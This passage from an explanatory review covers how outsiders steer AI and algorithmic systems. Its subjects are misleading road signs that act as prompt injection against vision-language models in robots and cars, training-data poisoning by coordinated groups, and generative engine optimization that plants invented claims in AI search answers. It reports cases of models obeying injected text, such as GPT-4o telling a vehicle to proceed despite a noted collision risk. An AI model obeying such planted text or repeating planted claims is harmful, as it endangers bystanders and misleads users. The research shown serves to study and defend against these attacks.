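The signs worked better on GPT-4o than on InternVL, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to GPT-4o's better ability to read text. InternVL's results overstate the signs' effect, because it often made the wrong choice with no sign present. In the street scenes, the sign raised its rate of wrong choices by only about 18 percentage points.

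In one robot trial, GPT-4o noted the obstacle and the risk of a collision, but told the vehicle to go ahead because the sign suggested that this was safe. Simple signs sometimes failed, though, and the researchers used a computer search to find effective ones. They tested off-the-shelf models on a small robot and in simulation, so their experiments don't show that a sign would fool a Waymo.

Later studies found the weakness in more models. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested ten, with physical trials in an office, on one floor of a building and at road level outdoors. It found that the effect shrank when the text was too small to read. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a benchmark in which misleading text lowered the accuracy of 99 models by an average of 26%. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based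 Robotic Systems* (2026) studies how text in a scene can also slow a robot down by making its model reason for too long.

Teaching a model to ignore signs would be dangerous because many signs protect people. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on both helpful and misleading text. GPT-5 could read the text but mostly left it out of its plans, so it resisted misleading instructions but also missed helpful warnings. In an edited street scene, a model told to drive forward ignored a "Road Closed" sign. In another, a model followed a billboard advertisement's instruction to turn right.

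When Chang and colleagues added a filter to an image-editing agent, it blocked every misleading instruction but also every legitimate one, such as a copyright warning. A system that makes three model calls worked better: one to read all the text in view, one to judge whether to follow it, and one to plan the action. For plain overlaid text, this system cut compliance with misleading instructions from 7.8% to 1.1% and raised compliance with helpful ones from 55.9% to 99%. The extra calls take time, so the system may be too slow for a moving car.

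### Why the car obeys a stranger's cone

Even a system that judges signs well would struggle with the cones in Santa Monica, because a cone placed by an annoyed neighbour looks the same as one placed by a road crew. Chang and colleagues classify a signal as helpful if following it leads to a safe plan, and stopping at a cone in an alley is usually safe, whoever put it there.

A simple calculation shows why the car should normally stop anyway. Let p be the probability that a cone marks a real hazard, H the cost of driving into that hazard, and S the cost of stopping for nothing. Stopping is the better choice when

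pH > (1 − p)S, or equivalently p > S / (S + H).

Suppose that hitting a road worker is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop. The car should then stop whenever p is above about 0.1%. Ignoring cones would make sense only if pranksters had placed more than 999 of every 1,000. A company that knows about the prank can therefore still be right to build a car that stops for cones.

Burbano and colleagues argue that authentication, such as checking who placed a cone, is a defence suited to closed settings, like a smart speaker that obeys only household members. On a public street, a car may have to obey a construction worker it cannot identify, or a passer-by warning of a crash. The researchers conclude that the car must judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its situation and task. This would help with a sign that directs the car towards pedestrians, but much less with one that would only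 make it wait.

Companies can still reduce the harm from needless stops. A remote operator who looks through the car's cameras may recognize a prank in seconds and send the car another way. If the operator can't move the car, somebody has to come and remove the cone. Speed matters because S includes harm to other people, and a robotaxi waiting at a false cone may be blocking a fire engine.

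## How much can an outsider steer, in theory?

Traffic cones and speed bumps work because people can guess how a car or an app will respond to them. Computer scientists have modeled this mathematically, with one side making a change and the other responding as well as it can. The models show exactly how much a change can influence the other side, but only under assumptions that often don't hold on real streets and in real markets.

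### Planning around the response

An outsider who wants to steer a system has to solve one optimization problem with another inside it. Kulynych and colleagues write this as

minimize over x′: C(x → x′) and −Bₚₒₜ(θ\*)

such that θ\* is the θ that maximizes U(x′, θ).

Here x stands for the inputs the system would have received anyway, and x′ for the inputs after the outsider changes them. C is the cost of making the change. The second line describes the system's response: θ stands for its settings, U for whatever its owner wants to maximize, and θ\* for the settings that do best on the changed inputs. Bₚₒₜ measures how good those settings are for the people the outsider wants to help. The minus sign is there because minimizing −Bₚₒₜ is the same as maximizing Bₚₒₜ.

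An outsider usually can't minimize cost and maximize benefit at the same time, so in practice it fixes one and optimizes the other. In the road-network model, the town fixed the benefit, keeping through traffic out, and looked for the cheapest way to achieve it. The Birch hotel can do the same. It trails the Alder by 8 points and gains half a point for every euro it takes off its price, so any cut of more than €16 wins the booking, and a €20 cut gives away more than necessary. The Birch can work this out only if it knows the agent's formula and the Alder's score.

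### Ten loans that change a bank's model

Kulynych and colleagues also tried the opposite approach, fixing the cost and looking for the greatest benefit. They simulated a bank that uses a simple statistical model to predict which applicants will repay a loan. They used 1,000 German loan records, 70% of which were for repaid loans. They trained the model on 800 records and tested it on the other 200, where it was right 75.5% of the time.

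The researchers wanted to help people who had little money in their bank accounts and whom the model wrongly predicted would default. These applicants can't easily correct the model themselves, because without a loan they can't show that they would repay one. In the simulation, other people take out loans and repay them, and the bank retrains its model with those loans included. These borrowers must resemble the refused applicants closely enough to change the model's predictions about those applicants, but the bank's current model must still accept them. To choose the loans, the researchers retrained a copy of the model with each candidate loan added and picked the ones that helped most.

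Adding ten loans, or 1.25% of the training data, removed 9 wrongful refusals in the target group. That fell to 7 when unrelated customers also took out loans before the retraining. Wrongful refusals of everyone else stayed the same on average.

However, wrongful approvals rose, and rose sharply from the seventh added loan, when the additions began to change how the model treated a loan's purpose. The bank would lose money on these approvals and might respond by tightening its rules. Kulynych and colleagues acknowledge that bringing poorer people into a system that charges them more can also leave those borrowers worse off in the long run.

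In the simulation, the group also had an unusual advantage: it could see the bank's training data and test its plan on retrained copies of the model. Kulynych and colleagues argue that a substitute dataset would often work, because changes that mislead one simple model tend to mislead similar ones. The size of the bank's dataset may be a bigger obstacle. If the effect depends on the new loans' share of the data, the group would need 12,500 new loans to steer a bank with a million past ones.

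### Adding incentives to an agent's surroundings

The borrowers changed what a system learned, which works only if its owner retrains it. An outsider can also leave the system as it is and change what it gains from each option. *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) studied this as "policy teaching." A policy here specifies the agent's action in every situation. The outsider, called the interested party, can attach extra rewards to some situations but has a limited budget and cannot give orders. The agent then follows whatever policy earns it the most, counting both its own rewards and the added ones.

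Their test case is a child walking home from school who would rather stay at the park. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the child gets 1 point for each step spent in the park, 1 point on arriving home, and nothing for being on the road. Each step counts half as much as the one before, so staying in the park forever is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. The parents consider leaving a treat worth 1.4 at home, and perhaps another worth 1.1 for each step on the road.

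| Child's plan | No treats | Treat at home | Treats at home and on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the park and stay | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Go to the park, then home | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Take the road, then go home | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Stay on the road | 0 | 0 | 2.2 |

With no treats, the child stays in the park. With a treat at home, the child's best plan is to stop briefly at the park and then go home. This treat costs the parents 0.7, because it comes at the second step and counts half. Bringing the child straight home takes both treats, one on the road and one at home, and costs 1.8. Smaller treats could also bring the child straight home, but any pair that worked would cost more than 1.5, partly because a treat on the road gives the child a reason to loiter there. Parents with a budget of 1 therefore have to accept the stop at the park.

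In *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, Zhang and Parkes (2008) find the smallest incentives that induce a chosen policy by using a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. They also prove that finding the best policy a budget allows is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case. On a 2008 computer, their solver for this second problem took about 20 seconds for a map of 16 squares and 4 to 7 minutes for a map of 20 squares.

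The outsider usually doesn't know the agent's rewards. Watching the agent shows which option it prefers, but not how strongly. A seller who knows only that a customer prefers a rival's car might offer a five-dollar discount that makes no difference. Zhang and Parkes suggest guessing the agent's rewards, offering incentives that would work if the guess were right, and observing the response. If the agent doesn't act as intended, its response rules out that guess and many similar ones. With their best way of choosing guesses, the process took fewer than seven rounds on average. Zhang, Parkes and Chen (2009), in *Policy teaching through reward function learning*, found conditions under which the number of rounds grows only logarithmically, so a much larger set of possible rewards needs only a few more rounds.

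The same three researchers, Zhang, Chen and Parkes, extended the idea beyond rewards in *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*. Here the outsider can make any limited change to the surroundings, such as rearranging a website or putting obstacles in a robot's way. Unlike the 2008 version, this version also allows changes that penalize the agent, such as a speed bump.

### When the designer moves first

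In policy teaching, the agent doesn't prepare for outsiders, but a company that expects people to influence its system can design for it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game in which a "Jury" first publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. A "Contestant" then sees the rule and may change their own data, at a cost. The Jury wants to classify people correctly as they were before the change.

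The Contestant's payoff is +1 if accepted and −1 if rejected, so acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection. The Contestant will therefore give up any amount less than 2 to be accepted, but nothing if acceptance requires 2 or more.

Hardt and colleagues use the example of a school that finds that pupils from homes with many books do better. Once parents hear this, they can fill the attic with unread books. Suppose only children from homes with at least 100 books will do well, and buying a book costs 0.05 on a scale where admission is worth 2. Parents will then buy up to 39 books to get a child in. The school can respond by raising its cutoff from 100 to 139.

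| Books at home | Qualified? | Cutoff of 100 | Cutoff of 139 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | No | Buys 20, pays 1.00, admitted | Would need 59, stays out |
| 100 | Yes | Pays nothing, admitted | Buys 39, pays 1.95, admitted |
| 120 | Yes | Pays nothing, admitted | Buys 19, pays 0.95, admitted |
| 140 | Yes | Pays nothing, admitted | Pays nothing, admitted |

The higher cutoff makes the school's decisions correct again. A family with 99 books would need 40 more, which cost exactly 2, so it doesn't buy them.

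This works because the school knows what books cost. For a broad class of cost functions that includes this one, Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods that come close to the best possible accuracy, but with arbitrary cost functions, even coming that close is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) therefore also considers the weaker goal of a locally optimal rule.

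In practice, a classifier's designers may need only a rough idea of how hard each feature is to change. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Spammers can easily change some features of a message, but removing a link to malware defeats the message's purpose. The method beat a standard classifier even when the researchers' estimates of this difficulty were quite inaccurate and spammers did only a little gaming.

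### Who pays for a stricter rule

In the table, the school loses nothing by adopting the stricter rule, but honest families have to buy books they don't need. In 2019, Smitha Milli and colleagues introduced a measure of this effect, called social burden. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) describes it as the least effort a qualified person would have to make to be accepted, whether or not they actually make it. The stricter rule raises the average for the table's three qualified families from 0 to about 0.97.

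Milli and colleagues proved that in their model, the institution cannot become more accurate in this way without adding to the burden. They also showed that disadvantaged groups can bear more of it. If a poorer family with 100 books at home finds each book twice as hard to afford, it would have to pay 3.90 to reach the new cutoff, so it would give up and the school would lose a qualified pupil.

The same could happen with a hotel-booking agent. If its developer tells it to trust a rating only after 500 reviews, forging a rating becomes expensive, but the rule also keeps an honest hotel that opened last month from getting bookings through the agent.

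### Gaming and improvement

Researchers distinguish gaming a rule, which changes only the feature that a system measures, from improvement, which changes the quality that the feature is supposed to indicate. The Birch could raise its average rating by posting fake reviews or by replacing its mattresses. Either might add half a star, but only new mattresses would help guests sleep better.

Hardt and colleagues' game does not separate real improvement from the appearance of it. They score every decision by what the Contestant was like beforehand, so a family that bought books and read them with the child would still count as unqualified.

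In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2019), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan model people who divide their effort among several activities, some useful and some not. The designer of the scoring rule sees only the resulting features, but can sometimes make the useful activity the best way to score well by choosing how much weight each feature gets. A booking agent that counted only reviews from guests with a paid stay would do something similar, because forging a review would then require paying for a room.

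The designer also has to know which activities are useful. Buying more books for a home will help the child if reading them helps, but not if the books merely show that the parents like reading. The designer can't learn which is true from a model that only predicts well, because the number of books can be an excellent predictor of grades in either case. John Miller, Milli and Moritz Hardt argue in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2020) that designing a rule that encourages improvement is at least as hard as finding out what causes what.

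### How small a group can be

One person who changes their own data hardly affects a system trained on millions of records, but a coordinated group can. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) reverse the roles in strategic classification, so that people anticipate how a company will train its model. They have in mind workers or customers on a platform, who are closer to insiders than a town beside a highway is. However, the mathematics depends only on the group's share of the training data, so it could also apply to people whose web pages end up in that data.

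The group agrees on a signal, such as an inconspicuous mark in a document, and a label that it wants the system to give to anything carrying the signal. Members add the signal to their own records and attach the label. Let α be the group's share of the data, and ξ the share of ordinary records that would carry the signal anyway. S(α) is the probability that the trained system gives the chosen label to an ordinary record once somebody adds the signal to it. As the survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) states the result, if the company's model is the best possible one for its data, then

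S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) · ξ.

Suppose a company trains on 100,000 records, of which 1,000 come from the group, so α = 0.01. The signal is rare, with ξ = 0.001, so about 99 of the other 99,000 records carry it by chance. The group's success rate is at least 1 − 99 × 0.001, or about 90%, because the 99 accidental signals can offset only a small part of the 1,000 planted ones. If the group contributes 200 records, the guarantee falls to about 50%, and with 100 it almost disappears. The same happens with 1,000 records if the signal is ten times as common, so a small group needs a signal that hardly anyone else uses.

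Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 30,000 resumes from a platform for freelancers. In more than 2,000 runs, they trained a small language model to identify each person's skills. A group that could change both the text and the labels of its resumes consistently controlled the model's output with less than 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than 125 resumes.

Freelancers often can't choose the labels a company attaches to them. When the group could change only the text, it had to alter about 10% of the resumes that already had the desired label, or 1% to 5% of the whole dataset, depending on the skill. This reliably added the skill to the model's list of predictions but did not reliably make it the top one. The group did worse when the company trained its model less, because the model had not fully learned the pattern the group had planted.

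Controlling a prediction helps members only if the prediction affects their income, for example by bringing them customers. The survey gives a lower bound on the benefit. If the signal affects a member's income only through the prediction, and being promoted by the platform is worth β, the average gain is at least S(α) · β. With a success rate S(α) of 90% and a promotion worth €200 a month, members gain at least €180 a month on average.

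Members also need a reason to join. Hardt and colleagues suppose that a member loses c by joining and that outsiders enjoy a fraction γ of the benefit without joining. Joining makes sense when S(α) − c > γS(α), or S(α) > c/(1 − γ). If c is 0.2 and γ is 0.5, the group must already have a success rate above 40% before a newcomer has reason to join. Above that level the group keeps growing, but someone has to bear the loss until it gets there. By this formula, residents might struggle to organize against a routing app, because everybody on the street gets the quiet whether or not they helped. That puts γ close to 1, and the required success rate may be impossible to reach.

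### When several groups act at once

The 90% guarantee assumes that everyone outside the group behaves as usual. Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, repeated the resume experiment with two groups, each trying to attach its own label to its own signal. In the worst case, groups that succeeded nearly 100% of the time alone fell to nearly 25% when another group acted at the same time. This can happen even if the groups aren't opponents or don't know about each other, because both are changing the same model.

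Karan and colleagues also simulated groups that raise or lower the ratings of particular films to influence a recommender system. A group's size mattered more than how similar its members' tastes were.

*Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) extends the theory to any number of groups, and *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) describes more precisely how they compete. Wherever a group plants a signal, it has to outweigh the largest source that pairs the same signal with a different label, with some margin for error. In the example above, two groups of 500 that want the same label do as well as one group of 1,000. If two groups of 1,000 use the same signal for different labels, neither has a guarantee of success.

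*Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) gives a lower bound on a group's success that the group can calculate from its members' data before it acts. The bound accounts for the opposing influence of everyone else, but the members' data can't show what another group is about to do, so the estimate could be badly wrong.

The resume experiments used small language models trained for a single task. A group's web pages would make up a far smaller share of the training data for a large general-purpose model. A rare signal reduces the share a group needs, but these experiments don't show whether it reduces that share enough for a group to steer a large model.

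### Predicting the response

All of these results depend on one side being able to predict the other. Zhang and colleagues assume that the agent has a fixed way of making decisions, that the outsider knows what it is, and that the agent doesn't consider how its choices will affect later incentives. Routing apps fit the first two assumptions poorly. Waze doesn't publish its algorithm, and it stopped registering Timothy Connor's false reports once it noticed the pattern.

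Repeated testing can partly make up for a lack of inside knowledge. Planners who type trips into an app to see which streets it suggests are doing an informal version of what Zhang and Parkes recommend. But each test shows only how the current version of the app behaves, and the company can change it overnight.

An agent that thinks ahead is harder to steer, because it may turn down a small incentive in the hope of a larger one. Zhang and colleagues report that a patient agent will end up doing what the outsider wants if it prefers every offer to no offer and the outsider cares only about getting one particular decision. They leave other cases open.

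The models of a single outsider also leave out anyone else who is trying to steer the system. Kulynych and colleagues warn that if several groups enter an arms race, those with the most knowledge and resources will probably win, although weaker groups may need the steering tools most. A method that protects residents when only they use it may therefore do little for them once businesses use it too.

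A contest can leave some people better off, depending on the type of steering. If the Birch cuts its price by €20, its score rises to 20. The Alder can answer with a €10 cut, which raises its own score from 18 to 23 and wins back the booking. The traveller stays at the same hotel but pays €110 instead of €120. If the Birch instead forges half a star and the Alder answers by forging a quarter of a star, the scores are again 20 and 23 and the traveller again stays at the Alder. But the price is still €120, and the next guest has less reason to trust either rating.

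## How do publishers and companies change what AI answers say?

Publishers and companies change AI answers by editing the web pages that answer engines read, or putting new pages where the engines will find them. They can't see how an engine chooses its sources, so a chair maker, for example, can only ask ChatGPT about chairs repeatedly and note which brands it names. Even so, an industry now sells help with this, called generative engine optimization (GEO). Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, surveyed 13 providers, whose published entry prices ran from $280 a year to $2,500 a month.

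### From a question to a cited answer

When someone asks an answer engine for the best office chair, the engine rewrites the question as one or more search queries, ranks the matches from an index of web pages and keeps the top few. A language model then writes an answer from those pages and links to some of them. A page can drop out at any of these steps, and its author can influence each one in a different way.

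Publishers can't choose the search queries, but they can try to anticipate them. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes companies that use a language model to generate many questions a customer might ask, and then write a post to match each one. When Wen and colleagues reworded 30 questions without changing their meaning, the Gemini models they tested cited a different set of websites every time.

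The engine can retrieve only pages that are in the index. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, published 56 web pages of invented claims on subjects about which the web held little reliable material. One of the claims was that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red. When they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each subject, the planted page turned up in 31% of the tests. But 15 of the pages were on new websites that nobody had submitted to a search engine. The rate for the other 41 pages was 42.3%, which implies that the 15 unsubmitted pages almost never appeared.

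The choice of website matters too. Liu and colleagues collected 17,211 citations from ten AI search services, six of them Chinese. Each service's 20 most-cited websites accounted for 20.5% to 70.8% of its citations. Many of these sites accept posts from the public. The researchers tried 22 publishing platforms and found that 15 made it fairly easy for a newcomer to open an account and post. Some services also favour their owner's sites. Baidu's Wenxin gave 24.4% of its citations to Baidu domains, almost 14 times the share those domains got elsewhere.

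A high position on Google doesn't guarantee a citation in an AI answer. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues tested 1,000 queries that asked for rankings, such as the most reliable smartphones. On average, the websites GPT-4o cited overlapped with Google's top ten by only 4%. Perplexity had the highest overlap, at 15%.

A page's text starts to matter once the engine has retrieved the page. Guerra and colleagues could study this step separately because ChatGPT's interface revealed its internal searches, which they reported to OpenAI as a vulnerability. They compared thousands of pages and estimated how much each feature raised or lowered a page's odds. In the table, × 2 means the odds were twice as high for pages with the feature.

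| Feature of the page | Odds of being retrieved | Odds of being cited once retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate technical terms | × 2.26 | × 1.71 |
| Statistics near the top | × 2.11 | × 1.17 |
| Sources cited in the text | × 1.34 | × 1.22 |
| Summary near the top | no clear difference | × 1.32 |
| Explanations in plain language | no clear difference | × 0.53 |
| Fluent prose | × 0.67 | × 0.58 |
| Keyword stuffing | × 0.37 | no clear difference |

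These are correlations, and the test questions were obscure factual puzzles. Pages that answer such puzzles may simply be dense and badly edited, so an author might gain nothing by making a page less fluent.

### Does rewriting a page help?

The practice takes its name from *GEO* (2023), a paper by Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues. They gathered 10,000 queries and tested nine ways of rewriting a web page. For each test query, a language model wrote an answer from five pages, and the researchers measured how much of the answer came from each page, giving more weight to words near the top. Without rewriting, a page's share averaged just under 20%. Adding quotations, statistics or citations worked best, raising that share by up to 40% in relative terms, so a page with 20% of the answer could end up with about 28%.

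*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested similar methods on more than 1,900 queries about news, debates, general web questions, retail products, books and video games. Most of the methods did little or nothing. Moving a page up the list that the model received, as ordinary search engine optimization tries to do, helped far more.

The two studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Puerto and colleagues measured how much earlier the model cited a page, not how many words of the answer it devoted to that page. A page with added statistics could take up more of the answer without being cited any earlier.

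Puerto and colleagues also let several pages use the same method at once, and the average gain shrank as more pages used it. Some of this drop is unavoidable because the pages compete for the same positions. If an answer ranks ten products, their average position is always 5.5, so ten sellers who all optimize can't all move up.

Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-BENCH*, compared 15 methods on the same test. (Their benchmark is separate from the 2023 paper's test set, which has almost the same name.) They used 729 products and other items, one ranking prompt and shuffled lists. When the results are converted to a list of ten, the best rewriting style moved an item up by about 1.1 places on average. A program that repeatedly tested texts on the ranking model and kept the best ones gained about 1.6 places. Methods that used the model's internal weights gained 0.3 places at most, because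 the texts they produced did not carry over to a new prompt.

Nimase and colleagues also found that much of a reported gain can come from how it is measured. They scored the texts one method had produced with that method's evaluation script and again with their own. The average gain fell from 0.25 to 0.05, on a scale where 1 means moving from last place to first. The same rewriting style also gained more than three times as much when Mistral-7B did the ranking as when GPT-4o-mini did. A method can therefore appear to have a large benefit or almost none, depending on the model and prompt used to test it.

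*Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) reports much larger effects from a method called CORE. CORE adds text to a product's description, such as a reasoned comparison or review-like text, checks where the model ranks the product, and revises the text. Products near the end of the retrieved list had almost no chance of a top place beforehand, but with CORE's comparisons or reviews they came first in roughly 80% of cases. Their poor chances beforehand support Puerto and colleagues' point that the order of the list matters, but the improvement shows that text written with feedback from the model can overcome a bad position.

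The experiment gave the text directly to the models, so Kong, Wang and colleagues tested CORE on published web pages in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026). They invented 80 brands and gave each one six versions of the same product, which differed only in description, reviews and, in some tests, price, by a fraction of a percent. One version kept its original text, and a different GEO method rewrote each of the other five. CORE's version came first for 76.3% of brands on ChatGPT, 67.5% on Grok and 66.3% on Gemini, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

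These figures are less impressive than they look. The team includes some of CORE's developers, and CORE's texts went through an extra round of tuning on ChatGPT's live rankings. The researchers also gave the engines the pages' addresses, so they didn't test whether the engines would have found the pages on their own. The results were also unstable. In one test with equal prices, Gemini put CORE's version first for 82.5% of brands when the links were shuffled. When the researchers used the same order for every brand, the figure was 23.8% with CORE's link last and 28.8% with it first. The link's position alone can't explain the drop, since it happened at both ends of the list.

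Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the text directly, reversed the result. It ranked CORE's version last on average and chose the original most often. A company that tunes its pages for one model may therefore do worse with another.

The popular advice to add statistics can also make accurate pages false. The standard instructions for this method let the rewriting model make up figures, and it did. A checking program flagged all 80 descriptions produced this way for numbers that the product's specifications did not support, such as an "18% improvement in heat retention." It flagged only six of the other 320 rewritten descriptions.

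### Why famous brands are harder to move

The training of the engine's model has usually covered well-known brands, so the model doesn't depend only on the pages it retrieves. Chen and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o by swapping the names of two competitors everywhere in the retrieved text. If the model relied entirely on that text, the competitors would trade places in its ranking. The swap shifted items by an average of 2.6 places for popular subjects such as family SUVs, and 4.6 places for niche subjects such as family lawyers in Toronto. In the popular rankings, 16% of the names appeared nowhere in the retrieved text. The model added Infiniti cars, for example, mostly from its training.

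*Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (Kumar, 2026) analysed more than 100,000 AI responses about more than 100 brands, collected between March and May 2026. When tracking began, household names such as Nike appeared in 73% of relevant answers, established mid-sized brands in 44%, and small brands in 11%. Ranked "best of" lists were the most cited type of page, with about 21% of citations. A single list can bring a brand into many answers, so a small company may gain more from appearing on someone else's list than from rewriting its own site.

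Kumar works for Ranqo, which sells GEO services and supplied the data. The study is also observational, so its figures can't separate the effects of Nike being in the model's training data, in more retrieved pages and in more shops. The figures do fit Chen and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that outside text has the most influence where the model has the least prior knowledge. That would help an honest newcomer and someone with an invented story equally.

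### Planting an invented claim

In April 2026, Liu and colleagues tested whether ten AI search services would cite articles written for the experiment. The articles covered a made-up concept, a made-up product, and an opinion on a question that people already discussed online. The researchers posted an article on each subject to nine platforms that AI search services often cite, and included distinctive phrases and figures to look for in the answers. Within a week, eight of the ten services had cited the concept. Only three cited the product, and three cited the opinion.

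The opinion probably did poorly because it had to compete with everything already written on the question. The product's failure is harder to explain, since it had no such competition, but that failure doesn't seem typical. Liu and colleagues repeated the test with ten more invented subjects, including products, foods and places, and posted three articles on each. Nine of the ten appeared in at least one service's answers. Across 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a planted article and 28.8% repeated its invented details.

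An engine can cite an article without repeating its claims. After Perplexity first cited the made-up concept, it linked to the planted articles in 37% of its answers but never repeated the distinctive details. Doubao, a Chinese service owned by ByteDance, repeated them in 66% of its answers.

Platform mattered more than the number of articles. Liu and colleagues wrote matched pairs of articles about little-known places, then published one of each pair on a frequently cited platform and the other on a rarely cited one. The article on the frequently cited platform always appeared in answers first. The most successful of the rarely cited platforms needed 20 articles to get noticed, and 40 articles on a self-hosted WordPress site got no citations in a week.

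A single page on a personal website can still change what AI answers say. In early 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published a page on his own site that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, citing a championship that did not exist. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the claim. Search engines had probably already indexed his site, which would fit Guerra and colleagues' finding that a page must be indexed before anything else matters. He was also asking about a subject nobody else had written about.

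Users get little help in spotting such claims. In Guerra and colleagues' tests, the engines gave a warning with only 26.8% of the planted material they cited or used. Asking in a sceptical tone made little difference. In an ordinary search, users can at least see when the only results are an unknown blog and two forums, while a written answer hides how thin the evidence is.

Deleting a false page doesn't immediately remove its claims from AI answers either. After Liu and colleagues deleted their articles on day 11, Doubao kept citing the made-up concept for the remaining four days of the experiment.

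Anyone can also pay for this service. Liu and colleagues paid a vendor $14 to promote a made-up medical imaging technique. Within 28 minutes, the vendor had put 13 posts on five platforms, using accounts that had previously posted about unrelated commercial subjects. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its invented details. This was a single purchase aimed at a single AI service, so it shows that the trade exists and can work, but not how often it works.

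### Can engines filter out optimized pages?

An engine could try to detect optimized text and ignore it. Nimase and colleagues tested two filters. One was a language model that judged whether a description was written to influence a ranking, and the other searched for promotional phrases such as "top choice." The table shows their results, converted to places gained in a list of ten.

| Method | No filter | AI judge | AI judge and phrase filter |
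|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated testing, with Llama-8B writing | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Repeated testing, with Qwen-14B writing | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| All rewriting styles combined | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Added statistics | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| More authoritative tone | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The judge missed most texts that combined every style, but the phrase filter caught them because they were full of stock sales phrases. Texts with an authoritative tone kept about half their gain when both filters were used. Together, the filters also flagged 10% of the unoptimized descriptions. On a site with a million such descriptions, 100,000 would be wrongly flagged. Nobody in this test was trying to fool the judge, so a determined seller might keep more of the gain.

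In *GEO-Flag*, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) built a detector for GEO in whole web pages. For 400 queries, they collected human-written, AI-polished and AI-written pages, and versions altered with eight kinds of GEO method. They trained the detector on the pages for 280 of these queries and tested it on the rest. They then ran it on 10,095 pages that Google Search and Gemini had returned for 1,000 real queries. It flagged 8.9% of all pages, and 16.4% of those whose stated last update was in 2026.

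These estimates may be too high. On ordinary pages, the improved detector's false alarm rate still differed by about 11 percentage points between human-written and AI-written text. It must therefore wrongly flag at least one of the two kinds more than 10% of the time, which is higher than the share of pages it flagged on the real web. If it wrongly flags AI-written pages more often, the apparent rise in GEO could partly be a rise in AI writing.

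Chu and colleagues worry that optimization can make weak claims look well supported. Someone could publish a falsehood on one site and cite it from another, so that a reader who checks the link finds a real page that makes the same claim. They found that 69% of the citations on flagged pages led to sources that were hard to check or had little editorial accountability. But they didn't examine citations on other pages, so the figure doesn't show that optimized pages cite worse sources.

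### Hidden promotion and the rules against it

Wen and colleagues argue that GEO is risky even when nobody lies. An answer engine reads only the few highest-ranked pages, so a small change near the cutoff can add a source to many people's answers or remove it. Those affected, such as a business that disappears from the answers, cannot find out why. Answers can also contain unnoticed advertising when a company pays for a favourable forum post, the engine retrieves it as evidence, and the user takes the result as neutral advice.

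Users can check the sources an AI answer cites, but Wen and colleagues argue that citations show only the pages the answer engine selected. On Google, by contrast, someone who distrusts the first page of results can look at the second. Wen and colleagues propose adding a button to answer engines that would bring up alternative evidence.

A stronger reply is that optimization often makes pages better. If the Birch hotel adds its true distance from the conference hall to its page, both the hotel and the traveller benefit. Wen and colleagues accept this, calling GEO benign when it makes facts clearer and adds genuine sources, and malicious when it relies on fabricated statistics, fake endorsements or hidden commands. Researchers can measure whether an honest rewrite also improves the answer. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) does so by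 scoring the usefulness of the engine's answers alongside the visibility of the rewritten page. Most of the ranking tests measure only whether the page moved up.

Even a forum post that is true in every detail can mislead readers if it doesn't disclose who paid for it. Better filters for false or low-quality text won't solve this, since the post may be accurate and well written.

Existing rules cover parts of the practice. Google's spam policies for web search forbid keyword stuffing, hidden text and pages mass-produced to manipulate rankings. A page that Google removes from its index can't affect an answer built from that index. In the United States, consumer protection rules require clear labels on paid advertisements. Wen and colleagues want policymakers to extend such rules to AI answers. They also want answer engines to demote sources that hide paid influence, as search engines do with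 spam.

According to Wen and colleagues, the OECD's AI incident monitor lists a 2026 case in China in which planted content allegedly led AI systems to recommend fictitious or poor-quality products. Microsoft has reported that companies hide prompts in "Summarize with AI" links to make assistants recommend those companies. Under OpenAI's rules, its models should give no authority to instructions like these, but most GEO pages contain no instructions and instead serve as evidence, which models are supposed to use.

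Labelling is difficult because an engine can't detect who paid for a page. Wen and colleagues suggest adding a label only when there is a clear sign, such as the code that websites use to mark sponsored links. This would avoid wrongly labelling publishers, but a vendor who posts from ordinary-looking accounts has no reason to include that code, so the label would mostly appear on content from companies that already disclose their advertising.

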